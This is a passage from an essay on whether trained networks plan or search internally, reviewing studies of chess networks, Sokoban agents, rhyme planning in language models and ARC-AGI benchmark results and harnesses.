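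The amount of data that deep networks need may even count slightly against the compression argument. A 250-character minimax program takes up about 2,000 bits, so a learner that always chose the shortest program consistent with its data would need only about 2,000 bits of useful evidence to find it, whatever the size of the board. Filling in the table for a 5 × 5 board entry by entry would take trillions of bits. If gradient descent strongly favoured short programs, it should learn tasks with short solutions from very little data. Deep networks often need a lot, which suggests that the preference is weak, though the reason could also be that the short program is hard to reach in small steps.

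Shah's argument applies more directly to a safety proposal by Hubinger and colleagues, who suggested that developers could make learned optimisers less likely by building many narrow AI services, each trained on a restricted task, instead of one general system. By Shah's reasoning, this would be far too expensive unless all the services started from one pretrained model. But that model would have trained on the kind of varied data the proposal was meant to avoid.

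## Chess, Sokoban and verse: looking for planning inside trained networks

Researchers can also look inside trained networks for signs of search. Games suit this because the rules determine what each move leads to and what looking ahead would involve. A network that plays chess well without a search program must either search internally or have learned enough to choose good moves without searching.

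### Strong chess without a search program

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to play chess. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, which produced 15.3 billion estimates. Their largest network, which has 270 million weights in 16 layers, takes a position and one legal move and predicts Stockfish's estimate. A short program runs the network on each legal move and plays the one with the highest prediction.

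| Player | Looks ahead at run time | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 270 million weights | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds for each legal move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Leela Chess Zero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |

By the usual rating formula, Leela with search should score about 96% against the transformer. In fast games on Lichess, the transformer reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 against people, but only 2299 against other programs. It can't have memorised the puzzles, because only 1.33% of their starting positions appeared in its training data.

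Some of the network's weaknesses arise because its only input is the current position. It can't tell that a position is about to occur for the third time, which makes the game a draw. When it is winning easily, it may switch between plans and never finish, because a forced win in three moves and one in five both count as a 100% chance of winning. Ruoss and colleagues added code to deal with both problems. When the five best moves all seemed to have a more than 99% chance of winning, the code called Stockfish, so the network had some help from search in games it had nearly won. A chess master who studied its games also found occasional tactical mistakes.

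The network's training estimates came from an engine that does search, so the network didn't have to work out good moves itself. Producing the estimates took the equivalent of 24 years of computing on a single processor. This is amortised computation on a very large scale, and it shows that a network can replace much of a search once an engine has done a great deal of searching to train it. The program that tries every legal move is also a search, though only one move deep, and the researchers wrote it themselves.

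We can't tell from good play alone whether the network looks further ahead internally. Ruoss and colleagues compared small networks with equal numbers of weights and found that those with 16 layers solved 81% of puzzles, while those with two solved 55%. More layers allow more search steps, but they also help with other calculations, and 32 layers were no better than 16.

### A future move inside Leela

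In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a chess program already in use, without the search program that normally accompanies it. The policy network suggests promising moves. It has 109 million weights and can play at a rating above 2600 with one pass per move. Like the network of Ruoss and colleagues, it learned from search, in this case by imitating the results of searches that an earlier version had guided.

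Leela's network keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine one square at a time. In one of the puzzles, White gives up a knight on g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook delivers checkmate on h4. If the network finds the knight move by looking ahead, its activations for h4 should matter before either player has moved. Jenner and colleagues tested this by activation patching:

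1. They changed one detail of the board, such as adding or removing a piece, so that the right move was no longer best. They chose changes that had a large effect on Leela but little effect on a weaker network, in order to avoid those that simple heuristics would detect.
2. They ran Leela on both boards and recorded its activations.
3. They ran it on the original board again, but replaced the activations for one square in one layer with those from the changed board.
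4. They measured how far the probability of the right move fell.

Replacing the activations for the square of White's follow-up move (h4 in the example) had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability from 50% to 13%. Among squares that were not part of the move or the change to the board, even the most important one in each puzzle had an average effect equivalent to a cut from 50% to only about 37%.

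An attention head is a part of a layer that passes information between tokens, which here are squares. One head in Leela often passed information from the square of the follow-up move to the square of the first move. Setting this connection to zero did more damage than removing the head's other 4,095 connections together. Other heads link squares that a knight, bishop or rook could move between. The researchers blocked the heads for the piece making the follow-up move from passing information out of that move's square. This greatly reduced the probability of the right first move in 60% of the puzzles tested.

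Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple model that predicts a fact from a network's activations. It identified the follow-up move with 92% accuracy. A probe trained on a copy of Leela with random weights was only 15% accurate, so most of the information must have come from Leela's training rather than the probe's.

These figures apply to a narrow selection of positions. Out of 900,000 puzzles, Jenner and colleagues discarded those that a weaker network could solve and those that Leela couldn't. Most of the 22,500 or so that remained involved a capture on the square where the first move had landed, often of a sacrificed piece, and the results were weaker for the rest. The figures are good evidence that Leela sometimes looks ahead, but they don't show how often it does so in ordinary games. The researchers also followed only the best line of play and did not test whether Leela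 compares it with alternatives.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the work to longer lines and found traces of moves up to the seventh, counting both players' moves. Probes identified the seventh move poorly, but better than they did in a random network. The head that carries information back from the follow-up move did the same for later moves when they followed the same pattern of captures. Leela therefore seems to reuse one component at different points in a line, as we would expect from Wentworth's argument for a few general parts. But this head mattered more in positions leading to checkmate, while another mattered more in the rest.

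To test whether Leela compares lines, Cruz chose 609 positions with two good lines, where Leela gave each first move a probability of about half. Disrupting the follow-up move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other, which suggests that it works out something about both lines before moving. However, the probabilities of all the moves must add up to one, so making one line look worse automatically raises the other's probability. The head seemed to carry information along each line separately.

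Leela may therefore evaluate several lines side by side and favour the one with the highest score. That would be internal search, even if it compares the lines only at the end. The score predicts which move an external search would choose, which isn't quite the same as estimating the chance of winning. Cruz leaves open whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching. In either case, many of the mechanisms are specific to chess, such as the heads that follow a knight's moves.

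### Solutions that Leela finds and then drops

Jenner and colleagues excluded the puzzles that Leela got wrong. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined such puzzles to find which move the network would have chosen after each layer. In 8,648 hard puzzles, an earlier layer favoured the right move but the final output did not. Nearly half of these solutions ended in checkmate.

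Look-ahead was still working in these positions. A probe identified the follow-up move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles Leela solved, and patching gave a similar pattern. But the later layers increasingly favoured safe moves. Of the right answers Leela dropped, 87% involved a sacrifice, and it usually replaced them with a quiet move. When Sandmann and colleagues altered the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 72% of the puzzles. The change also made it fail some puzzles it had previously solved, but far fewer than it newly solved.

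The preference for safety probably comes from ordinary games, where unsound sacrifices lose. The last layer caused many of these mistakes, but it also raised Leela's rating from 1670 to 2268 in a tournament between versions that stopped at different layers. The puzzle positions had most likely never occurred in training. When the researchers searched them with the method that supplies Leela's training targets, the right move received 93% of the weight on average, so training on these positions would have taught Leela to play it.

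Leela has a separate output that estimates the chance of winning from a position. In 97% of the dropped puzzles, this estimate was higher after the right move than after the move Leela chose. The policy network evidently doesn't consistently choose the move with the higher estimate. It contains both look-ahead and heuristics, and in unfamiliar positions a heuristic can override the look-ahead even when the look-ahead has found the right move.

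### Learning to push boxes

Sokoban shows planning more clearly, because a plan is easy to draw on the board. The player pushes boxes around a small warehouse until each stands on a marked square. Boxes can't be pulled, so one push into the wrong corner can make a level impossible to finish. The levels in these experiments had an eight-by-eight playing area with four boxes.

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) trained a small network, with about 1.3 million weights, to play Sokoban by model-free reinforcement learning, without giving it the rules or a search program. Each of the network's three layers holds a grid of activations that matches the board. The network runs all three layers three times before each move and carries its activations over to the next move.

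| Network | New levels solved after 20 million steps | After a billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated three-layer network | 80% | 99% |
| Large image-recognition network (ResNet) | 14% | 96% |
| Recurrent network without a grid | 5% | 74% |
| Network built around a planning algorithm | 12% | 56% |

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. They argued that a planner should cope with new layouts, learn from relatively little data and do better with more time to compute. Their network did all three. But a large set of heuristics might produce the same behaviour, so later researchers looked for planning inside trained networks.

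Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained their own copy of the network for 250 million steps. They reasoned that a network with a grid of activations would probably store a plan square by square. They therefore used simple probes to predict, for each square, which way a box would next be pushed off it, if at all, and from which direction the player would next step onto it. The probes could predict both from the network's activations for that square alone, and did so far better than probes given the board itself.

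When the researchers drew the answers as arrows, the arrows formed connected paths from boxes to targets, usually with a flaw or two, such as a missing arrow. Several paths grew at once over successive runs of the layers, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In one level, a longer route replaced a short but impossible one. In another, the network reassigned a box to a different target.

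Bush and colleagues then tested whether changing the player's plans would change its moves. In levels with a short route and a long one, they altered the activations to mark the short route as "never" and the start of the long route with the direction to take. The player took the long route in 90–99% of levels, depending on the layer altered. Random changes of similar size had this effect in about 30%. Redirecting a box worked less often, in 56–81% of levels, but still much more often than random changes.

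Extra time also improved the plans. When the researchers made the player stand still for the first five steps, the arrows came to match its later moves more closely. During training, the network began to benefit from such pauses at about the time its plans became readable.

### Walking in circles to think

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied the same design on harder levels. Their probe could predict where boxes would go up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Changing a box's planned direction changed what happened in about half of cases. This rose to 82% when they counted a case as a success if the change worked for any of the three other directions, because the network often did not make pushes that would obviously trap a box. When they stopped interfering, the network usually formed a better plan and followed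 it.

Giving the Sokoban network six extra steps of computation at the start raised its success rate by 4.7%, with the largest gains on harder levels. Without them, it sometimes pushed its first box onto a target too early and blocked the rest of the level. The network had also learned to gain extra computation steps by walking in circles before a push it couldn't undo. Its plan changed 60% faster during these loops than at other times.

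Each step loses the player 0.1 points and finishing a level earns 10, so a six-step loop like this is worthwhile if it raises the chance of finishing by more than about six percentage points. Training for reward alone taught the network when to spend more time on a plan.

Taufeeque and colleagues distinguish having a plan from searching for one, which would mean comparing several plans or parts of plans. They found strong evidence that the network has a plan, but no evidence that it scores each plan or holds several complete plans at once. The benefit of extra computation also wasn't greatest on the levels where the search algorithm A* has to examine the most positions. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search explicitly. Bush and colleagues looked at similar changes of plan and thought these resembled a search running from both ends.

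A second study explains how both descriptions could be partly right. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out part of the mechanism from the network's weights:

1. For each direction, the network has certain sets of activations laid out over the board. A high value on a square means that a box there will be pushed in that direction.
2. Some weights spread these values from square to square. If a box is going to be pushed right, for instance, they extend the path to the next square on the right, where the push would leave it.
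3. Other weights work backwards from a target to the squares from which a box could reach it.
4. Obstacles produce negative values. When a path runs into one, the negative value spreads back along the path and erases its last few steps.
5. Another path can then grow in its place.

The weights that spread the values contain part of a world model, since they record where a push sends a box. The whole process also generates possible routes and rejects those that fail. I would count this as a simple form of internal search, in which the standard for a route is whether it reaches a target. It probably isn't search if search requires scoring each plan and picking the highest, but a person finding a way out of a maze by trial and error doesn't score routes either.

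It is less clear whether the network contains an explicit objective, which Hubinger and colleagues require of a learned optimiser. The nearest thing to one is the set of weights that works backwards from the targets.

The procedure carries over to unfamiliar levels. The final part of the network fits only boards of the size used in training, so Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it in 2024 with a readout based on their probes. With this change, the network could solve larger levels, including one of 13 by 17 squares. Bush and colleagues saw plans form in levels with extra boxes or with walls that appeared partway through. They also found signs of planning in a ResNet, which has no loops, so Vendrov's exception for recurrent networks may be too narrow. But nobody has shown that a network trained on Sokoban can use its planning in another game.

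### Rhymes chosen in advance

Language models train on far more varied material than networks that play chess or Sokoban. The best-known sign of planning in one comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), which examines Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. Given a line of verse ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Activations associated with "rabbit" and "habit" appeared at the end of the first line, before the model began the second. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" activations, the new line ended in "habit". When they added activations for "green" instead, the model wrote a line that led up to "green", although it didn't rhyme.

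A network may encode a future word in its activations without using it, so finding the word there does not establish a plan. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) therefore sets a stricter test, in which researchers replace the activations with those from a verse with a different rhyme and check whether the output moves towards that rhyme. The changes to Haiku were a test of this kind.

*What's the plan?* (2026) divides planning into two stages. In forward planning, the model represents the word it is heading for. In backward planning, that word influences the words leading up to it. For example, a poet who has settled on "rabbit" needs to mention something a rabbit might do. The paper reports evidence of planning in 23 openly available models with 1 to 32 billion weights, and finds parallels with the results for Haiku.

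*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found much less backward planning in the Qwen-3 family. In the larger models, with 8 to 14 billion weights, changing the activations for the rhyme at the end of the first line did change the final word of the second. The researchers then gave the unaltered model the words written before the new rhyme and let it finish the line. If those words had been chosen to fit the new rhyme, the model should have tended to produce it. Instead, it returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. That figure is somewhat too high, because the test used only verses in which the model had originally rhymed. Still, these models seem to represent a rhyme in advance without doing much to choose earlier words that fit it.

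Haiku had at least two candidate words available, but that doesn't show how it chose between them. It may simply have used the more strongly activated word, without comparing the lines that would lead to each. Any standard it used to choose is also hard to identify, because a model trained to predict text has learned to favour words that both rhyme and make sense. A rhyme is only about ten words away, and planning a week's work within a single pass would be a large step beyond that, though a model can compare longer plans by reasoning in writing.

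### Arithmetic by many small rules

Addition is a good test of the argument that training favours short, general procedures. The method children learn at school is short and works for numbers of any length, so if the argument is right, a network trained to add should learn something like it.

Nikankin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found that language models do arithmetic by combining many heuristics, each of which responds to a pattern in the numbers and favours certain answers. For 47 + 38, one heuristic might favour answers between 80 and 90, and another might favour answers ending in 5 when the two numbers end in 7 and 8. Neither heuristic can do the sum alone, but 85 is the only answer that satisfies both. A network with enough such heuristics can do a lot of arithmetic correctly without going through the steps of addition.

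This is compatible with the Sokoban results. A language model meets many sums with small numbers, and a limited set of rules handles many of them. In Sokoban, moving a single wall can turn a good route into a trap, so rules that respond to familiar layouts are less reliable. This fits Hubinger and colleagues' expectation that varied situations favour search, and Vendrov's concession about mazes. Leela's network uses both search and heuristics, so it may be more useful to ask which a network relies on in a given situation than whether it uses one or the other.

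### A planner for one game

Leela's policy network and the Sokoban network are task-specific models, and the Sokoban network is tiny by current standards. Search can therefore arise without generality. This supports Shah's claim in the 2019 interview about what gradient descent tends to find, but it doesn't support the comment's argument from wasted data, because a planner for one game doesn't remove the need to train for the next.

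Planning didn't make the network sample-efficient by human standards either. At one move a second, a person would need about 32 years without sleep to make a billion moves. The network solved 80% of levels after 20 million steps, or about 230 days at the same pace, when the other designs were still far below that. Some of this advantage probably came from the researchers' choice of a grid that matches the board, since the recurrent network without one learned much more slowly.

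The Sokoban network's weights encode how boxes move, and they stay fixed during play. If a new version of the game had an icy floor, on which boxes slid until they hit something, a person would probably notice after one push and start planning differently. The network would still extend each path one square at a time. It might make a new plan after a box ended up somewhere unexpected, but that plan would contain the same mistake. These experiments give no evidence that the network could learn the new rule without more training.

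## ARC puzzles: learning a new rule from a few examples

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) tests whether a solver can learn an unfamiliar rule on the spot, which the Sokoban network seems unable to do. François Chollet, an AI researcher, published it in 2019 alongside the paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids and has its own hidden rule, which turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule from these pairs and apply it to a new grid.

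Chollet built the test around a definition of intelligence. He argued that skill is a poor measure, because a developer can get a great deal of skill at one task by building in knowledge or supplying more practice. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded and which now runs the tests, sums up his alternative as "skill-acquisition efficiency". For a single task, the core of his formula is a ratio:

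generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

The numerator measures how far the task goes beyond what the system has already encountered. The denominator adds the relevant knowledge the system started with to the practice it has had since. Chollet then averages this ratio over a wide range of tasks.

Unlike sample efficiency, Chollet's ratio gives a learner a lower score if it started with more prior knowledge and achieved the same result. Suppose two players master a new card game in ten hands, but one has already practised a thousand similar games. They were equally sample-efficient on the new game, but Chollet would call the player without the practice more intelligent.

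Nobody can measure the denominator of this ratio for a model trained on trillions of tokens, so ARC tries to make extra knowledge useless. Its puzzles require only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as basic geometry and the idea that objects persist. They contain no words, and ARC Prize keeps the puzzles it uses for official scores secret.

### Two examples and one rule

The puzzle below is invented and easier than real ARC puzzles, whose grids have up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours. B stands for blue, R for red and a dot for black.

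```
          Example 1     Example 2     Test

Input     B . .         B B .         B . .
          B B .         B . .         . . .
          B . .         . . .         B B .

Output    . . R         . R R           ?
          . R R         . . R
          . . R         . . .
```

In both examples the shape turns red and moves. Example 1 fits either a left-to-right reflection or a half turn. Example 2 rules out the half turn, but would also fit a quarter turn clockwise. Only the reflection fits both examples, so the missing grid has red cells in the top right, bottom middle and bottom right.

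Two examples are enough here because the solver considers a short list of rules. If it allowed every possible rule, it would learn nothing about the third grid from the first two. The list combines the eight ways to turn or reflect a square grid, including leaving it unchanged, with the 90 ways to change one of ten colours into another, which gives 720 rules. Only two of these fit the first example, and only one fits both. An ARC example can rule out hundreds of rules at once because it shows a whole grid, whereas a hand in the first section's card game could at best halve the candidates.

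### From 3% to over 90%

People take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle from the first version, ARC-AGI-1, and about 300 seconds to solve one from ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025. The newer puzzles often combine several rules or apply them in sequence. ARC Prize tested them on more than 400 people to make sure each was solvable.

| Date | System | Score on ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | 3.0% |
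| Late 2025 | NVARC, winner of the year's competition | 24% |
| December 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% |
| November 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 | 95.8% |

The last two figures come from ARC Prize's *Results*, a table of verified scores. The competition uses its own secret puzzles and tightly limits computing power, so NVARC's score isn't directly comparable with the others. ARC Prize put NVARC's cost at $0.20 a puzzle, against $2.20 for Claude Opus 4.5.

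### Where each solver searches

All solvers see the same few examples for each puzzle. They differ in how much they have practised beforehand and how they look for the rule.

| Solver | Practice before the test | Where it looks for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | None, but its makers built in core knowledge | An outside program |
| NVARC | A large set of generated puzzles | The weights, which change during the test |
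| Tiny Recursive Model | About a thousand puzzles, each in many variations | Repeated passes through a small network |
| Reasoning models such as o3 and GPT-5.6 | A very large body of text, plus an unpublished amount of practice at solving problems | Written text |

The oldest method is program search, which won the first ARC competition in 2020 with a score of about 20% on ARC-AGI-1. Programmers write a library of simple operations, such as "reflect" and "change colour". The computer combines these into programs and keeps any that give the correct output for every example. The number of candidates grows quickly with program length. A library of 100 operations gives 10,000 two-step programs and 10 billion five-step programs.

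*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a recent version called AlexNot, which contains no neural network. It evolves programs, favouring those that compress the examples best, and uses pattern detectors based on core knowledge to guide the search. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles using 30 seconds of processor time on each. This is low by current standards, but it shows that a solver that searches with suitable priors can learn some new rules without any training data.

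NVARC adjusts a network's weights during the test. Its network has 4 billion weights and had practised on synthetic puzzles beforehand. A typical system of this kind works as follows:

1. It takes the test puzzle's examples, hides the output of one and trains the network to predict it from the rest.
2. It makes more practice items by turning or reflecting all the grids and by swapping colours. The invented puzzle has two outputs to hide, eight orientations and 72 ways to replace blue and red with other colours, which makes 1,152 items.
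3. It runs the adjusted network on the test input.
4. It restores the original weights before the next puzzle.

The 1,152 items contain no information about the rule beyond what is in the original two examples. Like an Atari agent's imagined play, they only let gradient descent get more out of the same data. Training before the test also matters. In 2024 a team led by Jack Cole had the best score on ARC-AGI-1 with this method, at 34%. Chollet attributed the score to training on millions of generated puzzles combined with further training on each test puzzle, which let the model learn from that puzzle.

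Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's *Less is More: Recursive Reasoning with Tiny Networks* (2025) describes the Tiny Recursive Model, which has only about 7 million weights. The paper won ARC Prize's first prize for papers that year. The network keeps a current answer and a separate set of numbers as working memory. In each of up to 16 rounds, it updates the memory several times and then uses it to revise the answer. It scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

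Evidently a solver can get quite far on these puzzles without training on any text. But the training data included the examples from the test puzzles, though not the answers, so the model learned partly by adjusting its weights to those examples. The model revises one answer rather than choosing among several, so, as with gradient descent, it is doubtful whether the process should be called a search.

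*ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025) supports the idea that part of the difficulty is visual. Most solvers based on language models read a grid as a string of numbers, in which two cells that touch vertically may be 30 symbols apart. This paper's solver instead treats the grid as a picture. It uses a standard image-recognition network, trained from scratch on ARC puzzles and then again on each test puzzle. It scored about 60% on ARC-AGI-1, far above other systems trained only on ARC data. The improvement came from a format that made it easier to learn which cells are neighbours, rather than from a larger body of knowledge.

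Reasoning models have had the most success. Developers train them, largely by reinforcement learning, to write out intermediate steps before answering. Given the invented puzzle, such a model might write that the shape makes half a turn, find that this fails on Example 2, and try a reflection. The model searches for the rule in the text it writes, while its weights stay fixed. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, language models without such reasoning still did badly even on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, so pretraining alone was not enough. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on that year's competition, describes repeatedly refining an answer to a single puzzle as the common theme of the year's progress.

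### Games without instructions

By 2026 ARC Prize suspected that developers had trained their models on huge numbers of similar puzzles. Its next test, ARC-AGI-3, uses games in which the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. There are 25 public games and two hidden sets of 55. ARC Prize made the hidden games harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them.

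A system's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. If people needed h actions for a level and the system needed a, the level earns

(h/a)²

with a cap slightly above full marks for a system that beats the human count. A system that needs twice as many actions as people therefore gets 25% for the level. ARC Prize stops the system after five times the human number of actions, at which point a completed level would earn only 4%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5. Suppose a system matches people on the first two levels, takes twice as many actions on the third and then gets stuck:

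(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25) / 15 = 25%

Only actions in the game count towards the score, so a system can reason for hours between moves without losing points. The score is therefore a fairly direct measure of t, the experience needed for a new task. It does not measure computation or earlier practice.

The human standard is more demanding than it sounds. The claim that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished it, which was ARC Prize's condition for accepting a game. The figure for h is roughly the median among those who completed the level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

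When the test came out in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the leading models, at 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* later reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness, the software that shows a model the game and carries out its moves.

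### What a model remembers between moves

On the same day, Astra also scored 99.9% in another harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on earlier work.

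News reports compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out, the older model got its score in the Standard harness, so part of the gap comes from better memory in the new model's harness. The comparable figures are 7.8% and 62.7%.

OpenAI had already measured this effect on the older model. The official harness at the time discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after each move and deleted its oldest moves once the record grew long. The model scored 13.3% on the public games. When OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the score rose to 38.3%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that it uses one standard setup without provider-specific settings to keep comparisons between models fair.

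Tracking progress requires a shared setup, and ARC Prize believes that a future general AI should be able to manage with it. But human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago. If the aim is to test whether a system can learn a new game as people do, the Provider Adapter gives it conditions closer to theirs. It also doesn't supply strategies for the games, unlike some harnesses researchers have designed for ARC-AGI-3. One such harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another.

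By 20 November ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The list doesn't name the harness, but its 99.95% score for GPT-6 matches the Provider Adapter result. The new scores therefore aren't comparable with the 62.7% score and can't be used to extend the trend. They suggest that models from at least three companies can now learn these games when they have a good memory of what they have done.

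Astra also learned from less experience than people did. In the Provider Adapter, at its highest reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. ARC Prize had expected people to need fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games. Astra was much more expensive than people, though. Its best run in the Standard harness cost about $26,000, or roughly $475 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted.

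### Writing the search during the game

Astra worked out a shorthand for each game and used it to note where objects were, what each control did and which moves it planned to make next. ARC Prize describes these notes as compact world models. Astra can correct them during play because, unlike the Sokoban network's knowledge of how boxes move, they are not stored in the weights.

ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run its own code. In a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find a way through the maze. It then added rules for combat and later for moving guards, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened. This is much closer to what a person would do after one push on an icy Sokoban floor. But the human testers had no such tools, so these results measure the model and its software together.

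Smaller models can work this way too. A small, openly available language model that treats each game as a programming problem won ARC Prize's first milestone award for ARC-AGI-3 in mid-2026. *Schema* (2026) describes an agent that infers an unknown game's rules and writes them as a program. DreamTeam is a group of six agents that build and revise an executable model of the game. Its self-reported score on the public games is 38.1%, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*.

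Trying moves at random is a poor substitute for such a model. The winning entry in a 2025 trial competition scored 12.58% on three hidden games. It used a small network to predict which actions would change the screen, and explored as much as it could. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of ARC solvers, contrasts this score with the results of more than 1,200 people who played the trial games, mostly with success.

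Researchers disagree about how much of the remaining difficulty is visual. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) claims in its subtitle that perception, not planning, governs performance on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize drew the opposite conclusion from the harness that raised Claude Opus 4.6's score to 97.1%, because the model received the same grids as before. The result shows that the model could get enough information from the numbers when it had a suitable strategy and code to process them, but reading grids as numbers may still have made the task harder.

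### Practice or general ability

These results may show that models can now learn a new rule from a few examples, using knowledge and a habit of careful reasoning they gained from broad training. Alternatively, developers may have given the models so much practice on similar puzzles that the supposedly new ones are hardly new to them.

ARC Prize takes the second view of its first two tests. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could have a model generate new puzzles, solve them and check its solutions automatically, then train the model on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this could produce millions of puzzles, enough to cover most kinds of rule in the secret test. The paper says ARC Prize believes this has happened, "either incidentally or intentionally".

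Its direct evidence is thin. While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Those are ARC's usual colour codes, but the prompt hadn't mentioned ARC or given any colours. The model's training data must have included ARC material, but the public puzzles have been online since 2019, and a model could have learned the codes from those alone.

The scores on the games provide better evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 92.5% of ARC-AGI-2 and scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in the same month. Among later models, Inkling 2 Small and Claude Sonnet 5.5 have similar scores on ARC-AGI-2, 81.7% and 83.9%, but scored 2.55% and 72.44% on ARC-AGI-3. If the puzzles measured a general ability to learn rules, one would expect scores on the two tests to agree more closely. They differ partly because of memory, as OpenAI's experiment shows, and partly because players of the games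 must also decide what to explore.

Astra's results are harder to attribute to practice. The hidden games differ by design from the public ones, and ARC Prize rejected games whose solutions had too much in common. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that some researchers attribute Astra's record scores to heavy prompt optimisation. That explanation doesn't fit this test well, because the prompt ARC Prize published in March is five short sentences telling the model to win and how to reply. Still, OpenAI and its competitors had months to generate games in the same style, and nobody outside the companies knows whether they did. ARC Prize tries to exclude specially prepared systems from its official leaderboard, but it can't inspect their training data.

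ARC Prize called Astra a "step-function change" and meaningful progress towards generalisation. But it said it was not claiming that Astra is a general AI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, while the real world is more open-ended. Chollet had explained the reason for such caution in a 2024 interview with Patel. He granted that a system that memorised enough could automate many jobs, provided the work didn't change. He defined general intelligence as the ability to master any new problem quickly from very little data, and argued that no amount of stored skill can replace that ability in a changing world.

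The two readings conflict less than they seem to. AdA trained on 25 billion generated tasks and still had to learn each new one by experiment. Even if Astra trained on a million similar games, it still had to find out what the keys do in this one. Heavy practice would lower its intelligence on Chollet's definition, because practice is in the denominator of his ratio. But it would still be consistent with Shah's single system, which also needs a lot of training once and then little for each new task.

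If every new kind of task needed its own round of practice, that would count against Shah's system. ARC Prize thought in March 2026 that this was true of current models. It argued that their reasoning works only where they have plenty of knowledge and a reliable way to check answers, whereas human reasoning isn't bound by domain knowledge. The claim about humans is too strong, since people's movements became almost random when Dubey and colleagues hid the familiar objects in a video game. The claim about models can be tested when ARC Prize releases its next kind of problem. If models do well on it when it first appears, practice on that format can't be the reason. On ARC-AGI-3, they scored below 1% at first.

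### Whether search outside the weights counts

NVARC falls between the two options Shah considered, which were separate training for each task and a single general system. It runs gradient descent for every puzzle, but starts from weights that already contain shared knowledge, so a few examples can be enough. The optimiser that learns the new rule is ordinary gradient descent, which programmers supplied, so a general AI built this way would not need a learned optimiser.

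So far this route has done less well than written reasoning, though NVARC's network was small and had little computing power. Reasoning models fit Shah's conclusion better. The software around them mostly stores text and feeds it back, while the models learn in training to propose a rule, test it and try another. This also answers the counterexample of a predictor with an interface, at least for these systems, because engineers did not write the part that optimises. When Astra uses a path-finding program on a maze, the search runs outside the network, but the network wrote the program.

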